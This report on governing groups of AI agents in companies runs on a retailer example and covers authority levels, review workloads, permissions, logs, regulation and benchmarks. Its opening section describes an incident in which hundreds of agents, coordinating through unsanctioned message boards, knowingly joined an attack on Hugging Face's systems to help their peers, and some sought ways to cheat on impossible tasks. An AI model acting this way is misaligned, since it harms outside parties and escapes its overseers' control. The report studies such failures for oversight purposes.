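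On 11 July the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% after one of them confirmed a way in. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents knew the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help their peers. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. The attack slowed early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at once, probably because something outside the group shut them down. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

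Some of these details could be wrong. The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to read most of the very large record, and it made errors that they didn't catch for some time. They couldn't run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They also didn't check OpenAI's own report on the incident. In an earlier presentation, OpenAI said that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

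### Group failures and individual failures

A skeptic could argue that neither case requires a theory of groups to explain it. OpenAI used a badly behaved model, gave it impossible tasks and failed to isolate the agents. Shen's project manager agents wrote vague assignments. And if copies of one model tend to act alike, the 700 attackers may have all repeated a single bad decision. *Notes on patterns and problems* describes a test in which agents were so similar that if one would take a bad action, the rest would too.

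The objection is stronger for the attack than for the consultancy. Each agent can follow the rule "Don't break into other people's computers" by itself, and if every agent follows it, the group does too. The agents broke it individually and knowingly. The group gave them information, help and perhaps a motive, but this wasn't a case of 700 agents each behaving well while the group as a whole behaved badly.

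Other rules apply only to the combined result. Suppose the retailer requires a manager's approval for any purchase above $50,000, and four agents each order $20,000 of fans from the same supplier without knowing about the others' orders. Each order is within the limit, but the total is $80,000. However well the individual agents behave, they can't prevent this unless one of them can see the total. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group may lack its members' safety properties and may have dangerous abilities that no single member has.

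Shen and colleagues' main comparison rules out a difference between models, because the single agents and the teams used the same one. But their teams also differed from single agents in other ways, such as what each agent knew and whether anyone could refuse on behalf of the whole. Researchers could separate these causes by changing one at a time, with the same model, tools and total budget:

| First arrangement | Second arrangement | Likely cause if the second breaks the rules more often |
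|---|---|---|
| One agent with the whole goal | One agent with only a subtask | Missing information |
| Several separate agents, each with the whole goal | The same agents, able to exchange messages | Influence between agents |
| A team that stops if any agent refuses | A team that can continue without that agent | Lost refusals |

For the attack, the share of agents that misbehave is the important number, because in a large enough group at least one almost certainly will. If one isolated agent in 1,000 would attack an outside company, 20,000 isolated agents would produce about 20 attackers without any group effect. The jump from 20% to over 90% suggests that the agents influenced one another. But the agents that found the message board were often already looking for ways to cheat, and Wijk and colleagues studied transcripts almost entirely from agents that had used it. A proper test would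 give agents the same tasks in a sealed simulation and randomly choose which could reach a message board.

Even that test might show that the cause lies in the individual model. One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A tendency to help other agents belongs to a single model, and its developer may be able to train it away, but the tendency wouldn't show up in a test with no other agents.

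## Dividing authority between people and AI systems

A retailer usually can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can decide which actions the model's agents may take without approval. It has to set these limits separately for each kind of decision, because an agent that can be trusted to price a fan may not be fit to sign a three-year contract.

### Four levels of authority

| Arrangement | Retailer example | Suits decisions that are |
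|---|---|---|
| A person decides with advice | A buyer picks a new supplier after reading an agent's comparison | Costly, hard to reverse, and dependent on things the system doesn't know |
| The system proposes and a person approves | The ordering agent drafts a large order, which a buyer must accept | Costly, but few enough for someone to read |
| The system acts within limits | The pricing software changes prices by up to 10% | Frequent or urgent |
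| The system acts and people audit it later | An agent moves stock between stores, and a manager checks a sample each month | Cheap and easy to reverse |

A person makes the final decision in the first two arrangements, but inattention has different results. A buyer who hasn't thought about suppliers hasn't chosen one, but a buyer who clicks "approve" without reading has still placed an order. Engineers sometimes draw finer distinctions, as Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank did in 1978 when they described ten levels of automation in a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles.

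The cost of an error gives a rough test of whether approval is worthwhile. Let p be the chance that a proposal is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches the error, L the loss it would cause, and c the cost of a review. Approval pays if

p × d × L > c

Suppose a review costs $10, 1% of orders are wrong, and reviewers catch half of those. Review is then worthwhile for orders that could cost the retailer more than $2,000 if wrong. This calculation leaves out good orders that reviewers wrongly reject and sales lost while an order waits.

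Reversibility changes L. A wrong price that someone can correct within the hour affects an hour of sales, whereas a bad contract may cost money for years. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to approve them. During the 2010 crash, nobody had time to approve the futures exchange's five-second trading halt, so the exchange needed a rule already in place. The choice also depends on who has the relevant knowledge. A store manager who knows about a closed road should be able to change that store's order, even if the agent usually forecasts better.

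### Passing hard cases up

In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano explained why organizations settle routine cases at the bottom and pass hard ones up. Learning is expensive, so a firm shouldn't teach everyone everything. Its workers learn to solve the most common problems and pass the rest to a smaller group of experts, who may pass the rarest ones further up. The experts spend no time on problems that others can solve, but every question they receive takes some of their time, even if they can't answer it either.

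The best division of authority depends on how much effort workers need to learn to solve problems and to ask others for help. They should solve more problems themselves if learning becomes easier, but learn less and ask more if asking becomes easier. In 2014, Nicholas Bloom, Garicano and colleagues found this pattern among American and European manufacturers. Software that gave people better information was associated with more local autonomy, while networks that made communication easier were associated with less. AI makes both learning and asking easier, so the theory doesn't predict whether it will move decisions up or down the hierarchy.

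Workers in Garicano's model notice when they can't solve a problem, but an AI agent may not. It may fill in every box of an unfamiliar customs form without escalating it. If agents escalate only 2% of their cases, they may be handling the other 98% well or failing to recognize the ones they get wrong.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished two kinds of authority in 1997. *Formal authority* is the right to decide, and *real authority* is effective control over the decision. In their model, a manager has formal authority but learns enough to judge the options only with probability E. A subordinate learns enough with probability e. A manager who knows the options picks the best one, and a manager who doesn't accepts an informed subordinate's recommendation, provided their interests are close enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability

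(1 − E) × e

Suppose an ordering agent always has a recommendation and a buyer properly examines 20% of its orders. The agent has real authority over the other 80%. If the buyer accepts every order without reading it, the agent has real authority over all the orders and the buyer keeps only formal authority.

The model also explains why this happens to sensible people. A manager gains less from learning about the options when the subordinate is more likely to be informed and makes better recommendations. Let B be the value of the manager's best option, e the probability that the subordinate is informed, and αB the average value of what an informed subordinate recommends. If the manager gets nothing when neither is informed, learning about the options gains the manager (1 − eα)B. That is 0.75B if e and α are both 0.5, but only about 0.1B if both are 0.95.

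Aghion and Tirole saw a benefit in delegating authority, because subordinates work harder to find good options when their boss rarely overrules them. An AI agent presumably doesn't lose motivation when overruled, so this reason for delegating is weaker. It could still apply to the buyer, who may stop learning about suppliers once the agent makes the choices, like the café manager whose headquarters took over her decisions.

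Park (2026) points out in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system can also gain real authority by setting the options. A buyer can reject all three suppliers on an agent's list but can't easily choose a fourth that the agent left out. The AI vendor may even hold some of this control. Park compared versions of Meta's Llama model from before and after the training that gives a model its vendor's values. In 20 invented business scenarios, the trained version was much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances gave it a legitimate reason to. This isn't always a defect, since a company wouldn't want its agent to drop safety rules whenever a manager mentioned a deadline.

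### How well people and AI decide together

Even an attentive person doesn't always improve an AI system's decisions. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average scores by their standard deviation. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

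The combination of people and AI beat both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but trailed the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. In one experiment, an AI system identified fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy, compared with 55% for people. People who saw the AI's advice reached 69%, so they would have done better to accept all of it. On photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

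Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update by the same researchers, covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI and finds the same pattern. Combinations beat people alone by 0.53 and trailed the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35, though only 171 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The second comparison is also slightly unfair to combinations, because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the scores. Part of that performer's lead may be luck, and a company often doesn't know in advance whether people or AI will do better.

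Combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This is only an association across very different experiments, but it suggests that having a person redo the AI's whole decision may be a poor use of that person's time. In the 2024 analysis, just three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts in advance.

Ordering stock may be an exception to the general result. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 69 people play an ordering game in a classroom, each under three arrangements. The AI always saw what a standard ordering formula recommended. Scores are a standardized measure of profit.

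| Who decides | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| AI alone | 0.482 |
| AI, with a person's guidance every four periods | 0.464 |
| Person, advised by the formula and the AI | 0.534 |

The people helped partly by noticing lost orders. Some shipments never arrived, but the formula kept counting them as on their way, and the AI sometimes accepted the formula's figure. Baek and colleagues estimate that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the AI than either they or the AI would have done alone. But the average participant's gain was clear for only one of the three products. Each participant had only one product to think about, while a buyer with hundreds of draft orders to approve may never notice a missing shipment.

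Occasional guidance didn't help the AI in this game. A company that has its buyers supervise an AI instead of making decisions themselves could therefore lose the benefit of their judgment while still paying for their time. Baek and colleagues caution that a better model or a better way of giving guidance might reverse the result.

### Adjusting authority as evidence arrives

A company doesn't have to fix an agent's authority permanently. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting it before each decision:

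action = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation

The reference comes from a method the company has already validated, and α is the AI's authority, from 0 to 1. If the reference is an order of 10,000 fans, the agent recommends 12,000 and α is 0.25, the retailer orders 10,500.

The method keeps a probability for each condition the company might be facing, such as an ordinary week or a heat wave, and updates it by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in. It also tracks how reliable the AI has been. It then chooses α to maximize long-run value, minus penalties for risk, for departing from the reference, and for the cost of intervening. One of the penalties is α times a quantity that Dixon calls *Belief-at-Risk*:

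H × (1 + D) × C

H measures uncertainty, from 0 when one condition is certain to 1 when all are equally likely. D measures how far the probabilities have moved since the last decision, and C is the expected loss. Suppose a mistake causes a loss of 1 unit in an ordinary week and 5 in a heat wave. If the chance of a heat wave stays at 10%, Belief-at-Risk is about 0.66. If it jumps to 50%, Belief-at-Risk rises to about 4.5, and the AI loses authority unless its advice has become correspondingly more valuable. The AI's stated confidence alone doesn't raise its authority, which is sensible because a model can be confident and wrong.

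Dixon tested the method mainly on simulated investment portfolios. When the AI started to fail, a portfolio that gave it full authority fell 34.8% from its peak, compared with 12.5% under the adaptive policy and 11.8% under the reference alone. When the AI was excellent, full authority produced growth of 8.9% a year, the adaptive policy 6.1% and the reference 4.7%, so the adaptive policy gave up two-thirds of the gain the AI could have provided over the reference. The adaptive policy beat five simpler rules in three of four simulated conditions, but the score used to compare them rewards much the same things the policy is built to pursue.

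Blending works for quantities, such as the size of an order or an investment, but not for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to sign a contract. For those, the retailer would have to move the agent between the four levels. Random checks can help it decide when to do so. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen orders and find no serious error, the company can be about 95% confident that the true rate of serious errors is below 1%. It would have to start counting again when the vendor replaces the model, since teams using two successive versions of Claude Opus behaved very differently in Shen and colleagues' tests. It would also need to keep checking some orders after raising the agent's authority, or it would have no new evidence for lowering that authority.

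### The review load

Suppose a company has 1,000 agents that each make 20 decisions a day and escalate 2% of them. That is 20,000 decisions and 400 escalated cases a day. If each case takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 67 hours of review a day. If one person can review for six hours a day, the company needs 12 reviewers, and each can support about 90 agents.

If the escalation rate doubles to 4%, the company has 800 cases a day and needs 133 hours of review, or 23 people. Its 12 reviewers can handle only 432 cases a day, so 368 are left over. After five days, 1,840 cases are waiting, more than four days' work. The reviewers could instead keep up by spending 5.4 minutes on each case. Managers are less likely to notice these shorter reviews because no queue forms.

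Doubling the number of agents, or the number of decisions each one makes, has the same effect. A sudden jump is also more likely than it seems, because copies of one model tend to escalate the same kinds of cases. A new customs form, for example, could make hundreds of them escalate on the same morning. If agents escalated independently, the daily total would stay between about 360 and 440 on 95% of days.

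Requiring people to approve every decision would take far more work. Even at one minute per decision, approving 20,000 decisions a day would take 333 hours a day and occupy 56 people.

### Code review under a mandate to double output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of one software company asked engineers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured in merged *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to code that colleagues normally review before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

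Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold because more people were also submitting code, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
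| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving twice as many without comment. A reviewer may approve without comment after reading the code and finding nothing wrong, but it would be odd if the extra changes, which were larger than before, needed so little comment.

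The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes didn't rise, so quality didn't suddenly collapse at the company. Perhaps the missing comments had rarely prevented serious errors, or the AI reviewers caught the same errors. Reversals also don't capture security flaws or code that will be hard to maintain, so the damage might take longer to appear. He and colleagues can't separate these explanations because their data come from a single company, where developers weren't randomly assigned to use AI. Developers elsewhere report a similar burden. In a survey in *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent users of generative AI said it hadn't reduced the time they spent reviewing code.

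### Approval as a safeguard and as a formality

Human approval has advantages. People can know things that no system recorded, and their errors may differ from those of a second AI model trained on similar data. Approval can stop an irreversible action before it happens, which an audit can't do. It also gives the company someone who can explain the decision, and the law sometimes requires human oversight.

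These advantages depend on d, the chance that the reviewer catches an error. Someone who approves hundreds of good orders in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad, and has less time to check each order as the volume grows. If d falls close to zero, approval costs money and prevents almost no errors. It can even do harm if managers raise the agent's spending limit because they believe someone is checking. The reviewer may then take the blame for a decision that the agent effectively made. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

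A company can measure d instead of assuming it. Airport security services project images of weapons into X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice. The retailer could likewise plant faulty orders among the real ones, as long as it cancels any that get through.

### Sampling, thresholds and specialists

The usual response to the problem of scale is to review fewer decisions but review each one properly. In the example with 1,000 agents, nobody sees the 19,600 decisions that the agents don't escalate. Suppose 1% of these are wrong. A random sample of 200 would take 33 hours to review and contain two errors on average, with an 87% chance of at least one. Over a few weeks, the company would get a good estimate of the error rate, but sampling wouldn't stop most individual errors. If two of the 19,600 decisions were disastrous, the sample would have only a 2% chance of including either,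 and even then the review might come too late.

Thresholds can catch rare, expensive cases if the company knows where to look. The $2,000 threshold in the earlier example should apply to the combined total of related orders, not to each one. He and his colleagues recommend deciding in advance which code changes may skip human review, and monitoring the changes people no longer read. That seems better than letting tired reviewers decide case by case.

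A threshold based on who is more likely to be right is harder to set. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) cites a large body of research on *learning to defer*, in which a system learns which cases to leave to a person. The gain could be large. On one set of 717 questions in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people were right 46.1% of the time and the better AI model 53.4%. Perfectly routing each question to a person or the model would have raised accuracy to 70.4%, which implies that a person was right and the model wrong on about 17% of the questions. But none of the routing rules tested beat the model alone.

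Specialist reviewers raise d and may need less time per case. At six minutes each instead of ten, the 400 daily cases would take 40 hours instead of 67. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) describes a system that learns to send each case to a model or one of several human experts. The retailer could start with plain rules, such as sending safety certificates to its compliance staff and unusual delivery terms to a senior buyer.

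The retailer also needs a way to train new specialists. Senior buyers learned to recognize a bad contract by handling thousands of ordinary ones, which the agents now settle. The retailer may need to give junior buyers some routine orders to decide without advice. That would take some time and lead to a few mistakes, but it would also give the company an up-to-date measure of how well its people do without the agent.

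## Rules, records and tests for the whole set of systems

A buyer who reviews one order and a marketing manager who reviews one discount can both be right while the retailer earns less, because neither sees the other's decision. Suppose the retailer buys fans for $20 and normally sells 10,000 a week at $40, earning $200,000 after paying the supplier. Its pricing software calculates that a price of $36 would sell 13,000 fans and earn $208,000, so it cuts the price. But the finance department only allows the ordering agent to supply the stores with up to 11,000 fans a week. The stores sell 11,000 fans at $36, turn away 2,000 customers and earn $176,000.

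The discount would have earned an extra $8,000 without the limit, and the limit would have cost nothing at the normal price. Together they cost the retailer $24,000, although both systems stayed within their authority.

### Listing the systems and what they may do

To prevent this, the retailer first needs an inventory of every system that affects such decisions, with its version, its purpose, what it can change and the person responsible for it. The inventory has to include ordinary software, because the stock limit is a number in a settings file and a list of AI tools would omit that side of the conflict. Each entry also needs to include the reasons for the system's settings. If the manager who set the limit at 11,000 has left, nobody may know whether it reflects the size of the warehouse or a cash budget that the company could raise.

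The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends that one central system issue and track identities and permissions for all of an organization's agents. This should prevent *agent sprawl*, in which departments create agents faster than anyone can track them. The framework also recommends tying each identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A supervising agent can't be held responsible as an employee can, so the chain of responsibility should end with a person.

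Permissions should be narrow and temporary, and an agent shouldn't be able to pass them on to another agent. As a rule of thumb, people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. If a marketing manager can't raise the stock limit, the agent running her promotion shouldn't be able to either. IMDA prefers such limits to be built into the software, since an agent may not follow an instruction in its prompt.

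One of its case studies comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy technology and uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the human resources director issues a credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total it may pay out. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those terms. The example illustrates how a company can enforce a limit but gives no failure rate.

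However, permissions would not have saved the retailer's $24,000, because they block actions nobody allowed, and the retailer had allowed both the discount and the limit.

### Mapping how one decision changes another

The retailer also needs a map of which outputs are used in which decisions. For the fans, the sales forecast is used to set the price, the price changes sales, and both sales and the stock limit determine orders. The stock limit isn't used to set the price, so the pricing software set a discount that led to more demand than the stores could supply.

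Companies often build such maps by following data. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) propose tracking where an agent's prompts and inputs come from. IMDA similarly recommends *taint tracing*, which follows untrusted data through a system to find out what it could affect. But the price affects orders through customers, not through a file the pricing software sends to the ordering agent. A map based only on data transfers would miss this link, so someone who knows the business has to add it.

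Connecting two systems doesn't help if they use the same term differently. If the ordering agent counts 1,500 fans still at sea as "available stock", but the pricing software uses the term for fans ready to sell, the retailer may again discount fans it doesn't have. Outdated records cause similar trouble. Cyber Sierra, a company that sells compliance agents, told IMDA that its agent for answering security questionnaires made mistakes when its files included expired documents. Its engineers fixed this by recording how the documents were related and when each expired, so that the agent received only current ones.

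Shen, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, propose a more ambitious version, in which a shared layer would translate a company's aims and policies into constraints its software can apply, then translate operating results back into terms managers use. The framework is conceptual, and some of its authors are affiliated with the company OptiMax AI.

### Deciding which system gives way

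In an IMDA example much like the retailer's, a customer-support agent offers refunds to settle complaints quickly, while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a certain amount. IMDA's sample controls for groups of agents are fixed message formats and limits on shared memory. These may prevent misunderstandings, but the agents' goals could still conflict, so the company has to decide which goal comes first.

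The retailer could choose among several rules. The table assumes that each dollar off the price sells 750 more fans.

| Rule | Price | Fans sold | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $36.00 | 11,000 | $176,000 |
| Block any discount that the stock limit can't supply | $40.00 | 10,000 | $200,000 |
| Make the pricing software find a price that fits the limit | $38.67 | 11,000 | $205,333 |
| Ask a manager to raise the limit to 13,000 | $36.00 | 13,000 | $208,000 |

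Blocking the discount is the easiest rule to build, and it prevents the whole loss. Finding a price that fits the limit earns another $5,333. Asking a manager to raise the limit adds only about $2,700 more, before subtracting the cost of storing 2,000 extra fans. The retailer should probably save its managers' time for products where more money is at stake.

The rule also has to cover missing information. If the pricing software can't read the limit, it should keep the current price. IMDA recommends blocking actions by default when the approval system fails. This is sensible for discounts, but blocking orders could leave the shelves empty, so the ordering agent might instead use a standard formula with a low spending cap.

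### Reconstructing and reversing a joint decision

A retailer may be unable to explain what happened even if each vendor's software keeps a good log of its own actions. The logs need a common identifier, such as the product and the week, and synchronized clocks. Each entry should record which version of which system acted, on whose authority, what data it used, which rules applied and what it did. An auditor could then establish that the pricing software cut the price at 9:02 because it forecast sales of 13,000, that the ordering agent stopped at 11,000 at 9:40, and that nothing compared the two numbers.

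An agent's own explanation can't replace this record because, as IMDA warns, the reasoning a model writes out may not accurately describe why it acted. Logs should also be hard to alter. Booth and colleagues ask how organizations can make them tamper-proof and link each action to the person who authorized it.

The retailer also needs a way to undo the decision. Turning off the pricing software would leave the price at $36, so someone has to restore the old price, and customers who have already bought fans will keep them. The order of the steps also matters, because if the ordering agent buys another 2,000 fans before someone ends the discount, the retailer will have stocked up for a sale that is over. For each kind of action, the company should write down in advance how to reverse it, who may do so, and by when. For example, it may be able to cancel a supplier's order until the goods ship.

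### One control layer or controls in every platform

A company can apply these rules through a single *control layer*, software that checks and records the requests of all its agents, or through the controls inside each software platform. Vendors sell products for central control, such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID and Alibaba Cloud's Agent ID Guard, which IMDA cites as identity systems for agents. The availability of these products is not evidence that central identity management prevents conflicts between decisions.

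IMDA suggests that a company could also build controls around the *Model Context Protocol*, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools and data. Because the connection sits between the agents and the company's systems, controls there can filter sensitive data, log requests and restrict agents to approved tools.

A control layer can record both the price cut and the fan order, which no single platform does. But it misses anything that doesn't pass through it, such as a discount that the pricing platform's own scheduler applies or an order that a manager places by telephone. Without a rule to detect the fan conflict, its log would contain two permitted requests and no warning.

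Controls inside a platform can use more detail. The pricing platform has competitors' prices and past discounts, so it can block a price that makes no sense for a product. But it doesn't have the stock limit, and the ordering platform has the limit but not the planned discount, so better controls inside either platform still couldn't check the discount against the limit.

A central layer is also a single point of failure. If it works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year. If it blocks requests during an outage, pricing, ordering and staffing all stop together. If it lets requests through, those systems run without its checks. Separate controls with the same reliability would each be down for as long, but rarely all at once. A mistaken rule in a central layer can affect every agent, and anyone who steals an administrator's password may gain control of them all.

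The retailer would probably do best with both platform controls and a central layer. It could keep its basic limits inside each platform, where they still apply if the central layer fails, and use the layer for identities, joint logs and the few rules that need data from several platforms. This would still not cover agents belonging to suppliers and customers. Booth and colleagues leave outside agents from untrusted sources out of their first project because an organization has less control over them.

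### Official rules and guidance

Governments have so far written more about governing individual systems than about how systems affect one another. US bank regulators issued one of the clearest official statements about these interactions on 17 April 2026, when they replaced their 2011 guidance on quantitative models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) tells banks to assess the risk of their models both individually and together. The combined risk includes "interactions and dependencies among models" and reliance on the same data, assumptions or methods, which can lead to correlated errors. The 2011 guidance had almost the same wording, so the idea is older than today's AI agents.

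However, the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider "novel and rapidly evolving", as well as simple rule-based software. If the retailer were a bank, the guidance would cover its statistical forecasts but not its ordering agent or stock limit. The regulators still expect banks to choose suitable controls for excluded systems through their own risk management. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

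NIST is still working out what guidance agents need. A February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues consists mostly of questions. One is how a company should decide, when an agent gains access to new data sources, whether a user may see an answer that combines them. An employee might be allowed to see a store's total wages and, separately, its staff list, but not the individual salaries that an agent could work out from several such sources. The draft drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a conference session scheduled for 10 November.

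A second project, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, adapts the agency's catalog of security controls to AI. It proposes one set of controls for single agents and another for multi-agent systems. (A September 2026 executive order requires US agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) As of 20 October 2026, the project's page had an outline for predictive AI but no draft for agents. The controls protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, so even a finished set might not detect two secure systems making incompatible decisions. NIST also has an initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on the security and identity of agents.

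IMDA's framework addresses interaction more directly. Version 1.5, published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a section on risks that arise when agents work together. It covers sprawl, conflict, miscoordination and tacit collusion, in which competitors' pricing agents might settle on higher prices without being told to cooperate. IMDA tells companies to test agents individually and together, and to review changes carefully because a change to one agent can affect others. Many of its examples still concern one system. For example, Dayos, which sells workplace automation, sorted its own computer-support requests by how bad an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review it. This helps determine how much authority to give an agent for each request, but not what happens when two permitted actions conflict. Conventus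 Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary but that organizations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

Under the European Union's AI Act, which is binding law, an organization that uses a high-risk AI system (a *deployer*) must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using such a system on them.

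These duties apply to one system at a time. The retailer's pricing software and ordering agent would not normally count as high-risk, but its staffing software could if it assigned tasks according to workers' behavior or personal traits. The Act requires providers to design high-risk systems to withstand errors caused by interaction with other systems, and to document how their product works with other AI. But a deployer that connects several products has no general duty to test the combination.

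The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and managing workers, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### A maturity model and what it leaves out

The L0–L5 maturity model in *Organizational Intelligence* rates how well an organization uses and governs its agents. Its higher levels require more autonomy, but also least privilege (no more access than the work needs), audits, independent verification, human control, and controls on changes to the arrangement. This avoids the common mistake of treating the most automated company as the most advanced.

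But the paper's summary presents the scale as a proposal and reports no test of it. To validate it, researchers would have to show that different assessors give the same company the same level, and that companies at higher levels later have fewer or smaller failures. A single level could also hide an important weakness. The retailer already had narrow permissions. Even if it added audits and human approval for large price cuts, it would lose the same $24,000 if the person approving the discount didn't know about the stock limit.

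### What AI benchmarks cover

Few published benchmarks test whether an agent will work well with a company's other systems. *Harder Than the Task* examines 522 prominent benchmarks for six organizational conditions: dependence on other tasks, divided information, authority, timing, conflicting incentives and changing circumstances. The papers for only 118 of them, or 23%, describe any of the six as part of the benchmark's tasks, environment or grading, and 60 of those describe just one. Although 312 papers mention at least one condition, only 81 benchmarks measure performance on one separately.

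| Condition | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|
| Divided information | 66 |
| Changing circumstances | 45 |
| Conflicting incentives | 44 |
| Timing | 34 |
| Authority | 27 |
| Dependence on other tasks | 19 |

Even these benchmarks often use a simple version of the condition. Divided information usually means contradictory documents, and only 4 of the 66 involve facts that colleagues hold. Of the 27 that include authority, 11 rely on a written policy. OSWorld 2.0 comes closest to the retailer's stock limit, with a simulated manager who posts purchasing limits and exceptions. Coverage is improving, though. Of the benchmarks published in 2026, 33% are described as including at least one condition, compared with 1 of 49 published before 2023.

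Claude Opus 5.5 classified the benchmarks from their papers and had to support each positive label with a quotation. It could still have misread some papers, and it would miss any condition that a benchmark contains but its paper doesn't describe. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, which supplies AI developers with training data and tests, so they have a commercial interest in demand for new benchmarks. The result also depends on which benchmarks are selected. Among 523 conference papers on benchmarks chosen because they involved organizations or games, 77% claimed at least one condition. Relevant tests therefore exist, but companies rarely advertise their scores on them.

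### Testing the systems together

No public benchmark contains the retailer's own mixture of software, rules and people, so the retailer has to test that mixture itself. It can start by replaying each week of last year, running all the current systems on the data exactly as they stood at the time and looking for discounts that exceed the stock limit. If such a conflict arises independently in 5% of weeks, a year of replays has a 93% chance of including at least one. At 1% of weeks, the chance is only 41%, so the retailer should also test the systems on difficult weeks that it invents.

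Replay is better at finding conflicts than at estimating profits. If the systems now set a price of $36 for a week when the stores charged $40, we can't tell from the records how many fans would have sold at $36. AI agents may also act differently when given the same data, so each week has to be replayed several times.

The retailer can learn how errors spread by injecting a fault. In a copy of its systems with no connection to real customers or suppliers, it might add a zero to the stock count, turning 9,000 fans into 90,000. The pricing software would calculate a large surplus and cut the price, and the ordering agent would stop buying. Both would be responding correctly to the false number, but together they would empty the shelves. The test should measure how long it takes for someone to notice, how many bad decisions follow, and whether the procedure for reversing them works. The retailer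 could also simulate a late delivery report, an unreachable manager or a failed control layer. IMDA also advises having agents attempt forbidden actions to check that the restrictions hold.

Removing one component at a time reveals whether the remaining ones work better without it. For the fan conflict, the full set of results is small:

| | No stock limit | Stock limit of 11,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of $40 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
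| Price of $36 | $208,000 | $176,000 |

A team that tested the discount without the limit would approve it, and a team that tested the limit at the normal price would find it harmless. The discount gains $8,000 without the limit and loses $24,000 with it, so the interaction costs $32,000. A full table for ten components that can each be on or off would have 1,024 combinations, although the components form only 45 pairs. The retailer can use its map to choose the pairs and larger groups of components most likely to affect one another, and test each group again whenever a component in it changes.

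IMDA also recommends introducing agents gradually, but a small trial can hide this kind of problem. If the retailer discounts fans in 2 of its 40 similar stores, it will sell 150 more a week, well within the 1,000 spare fans the limit allows. The fans won't run out until at least 14 stores offer the discount. To find the conflict earlier, the retailer could shrink the limit in proportion to the trial, giving the two stores a total of 550 fans a week. Customers would want 650 at the lower price, so the shortage would appear in the first week.
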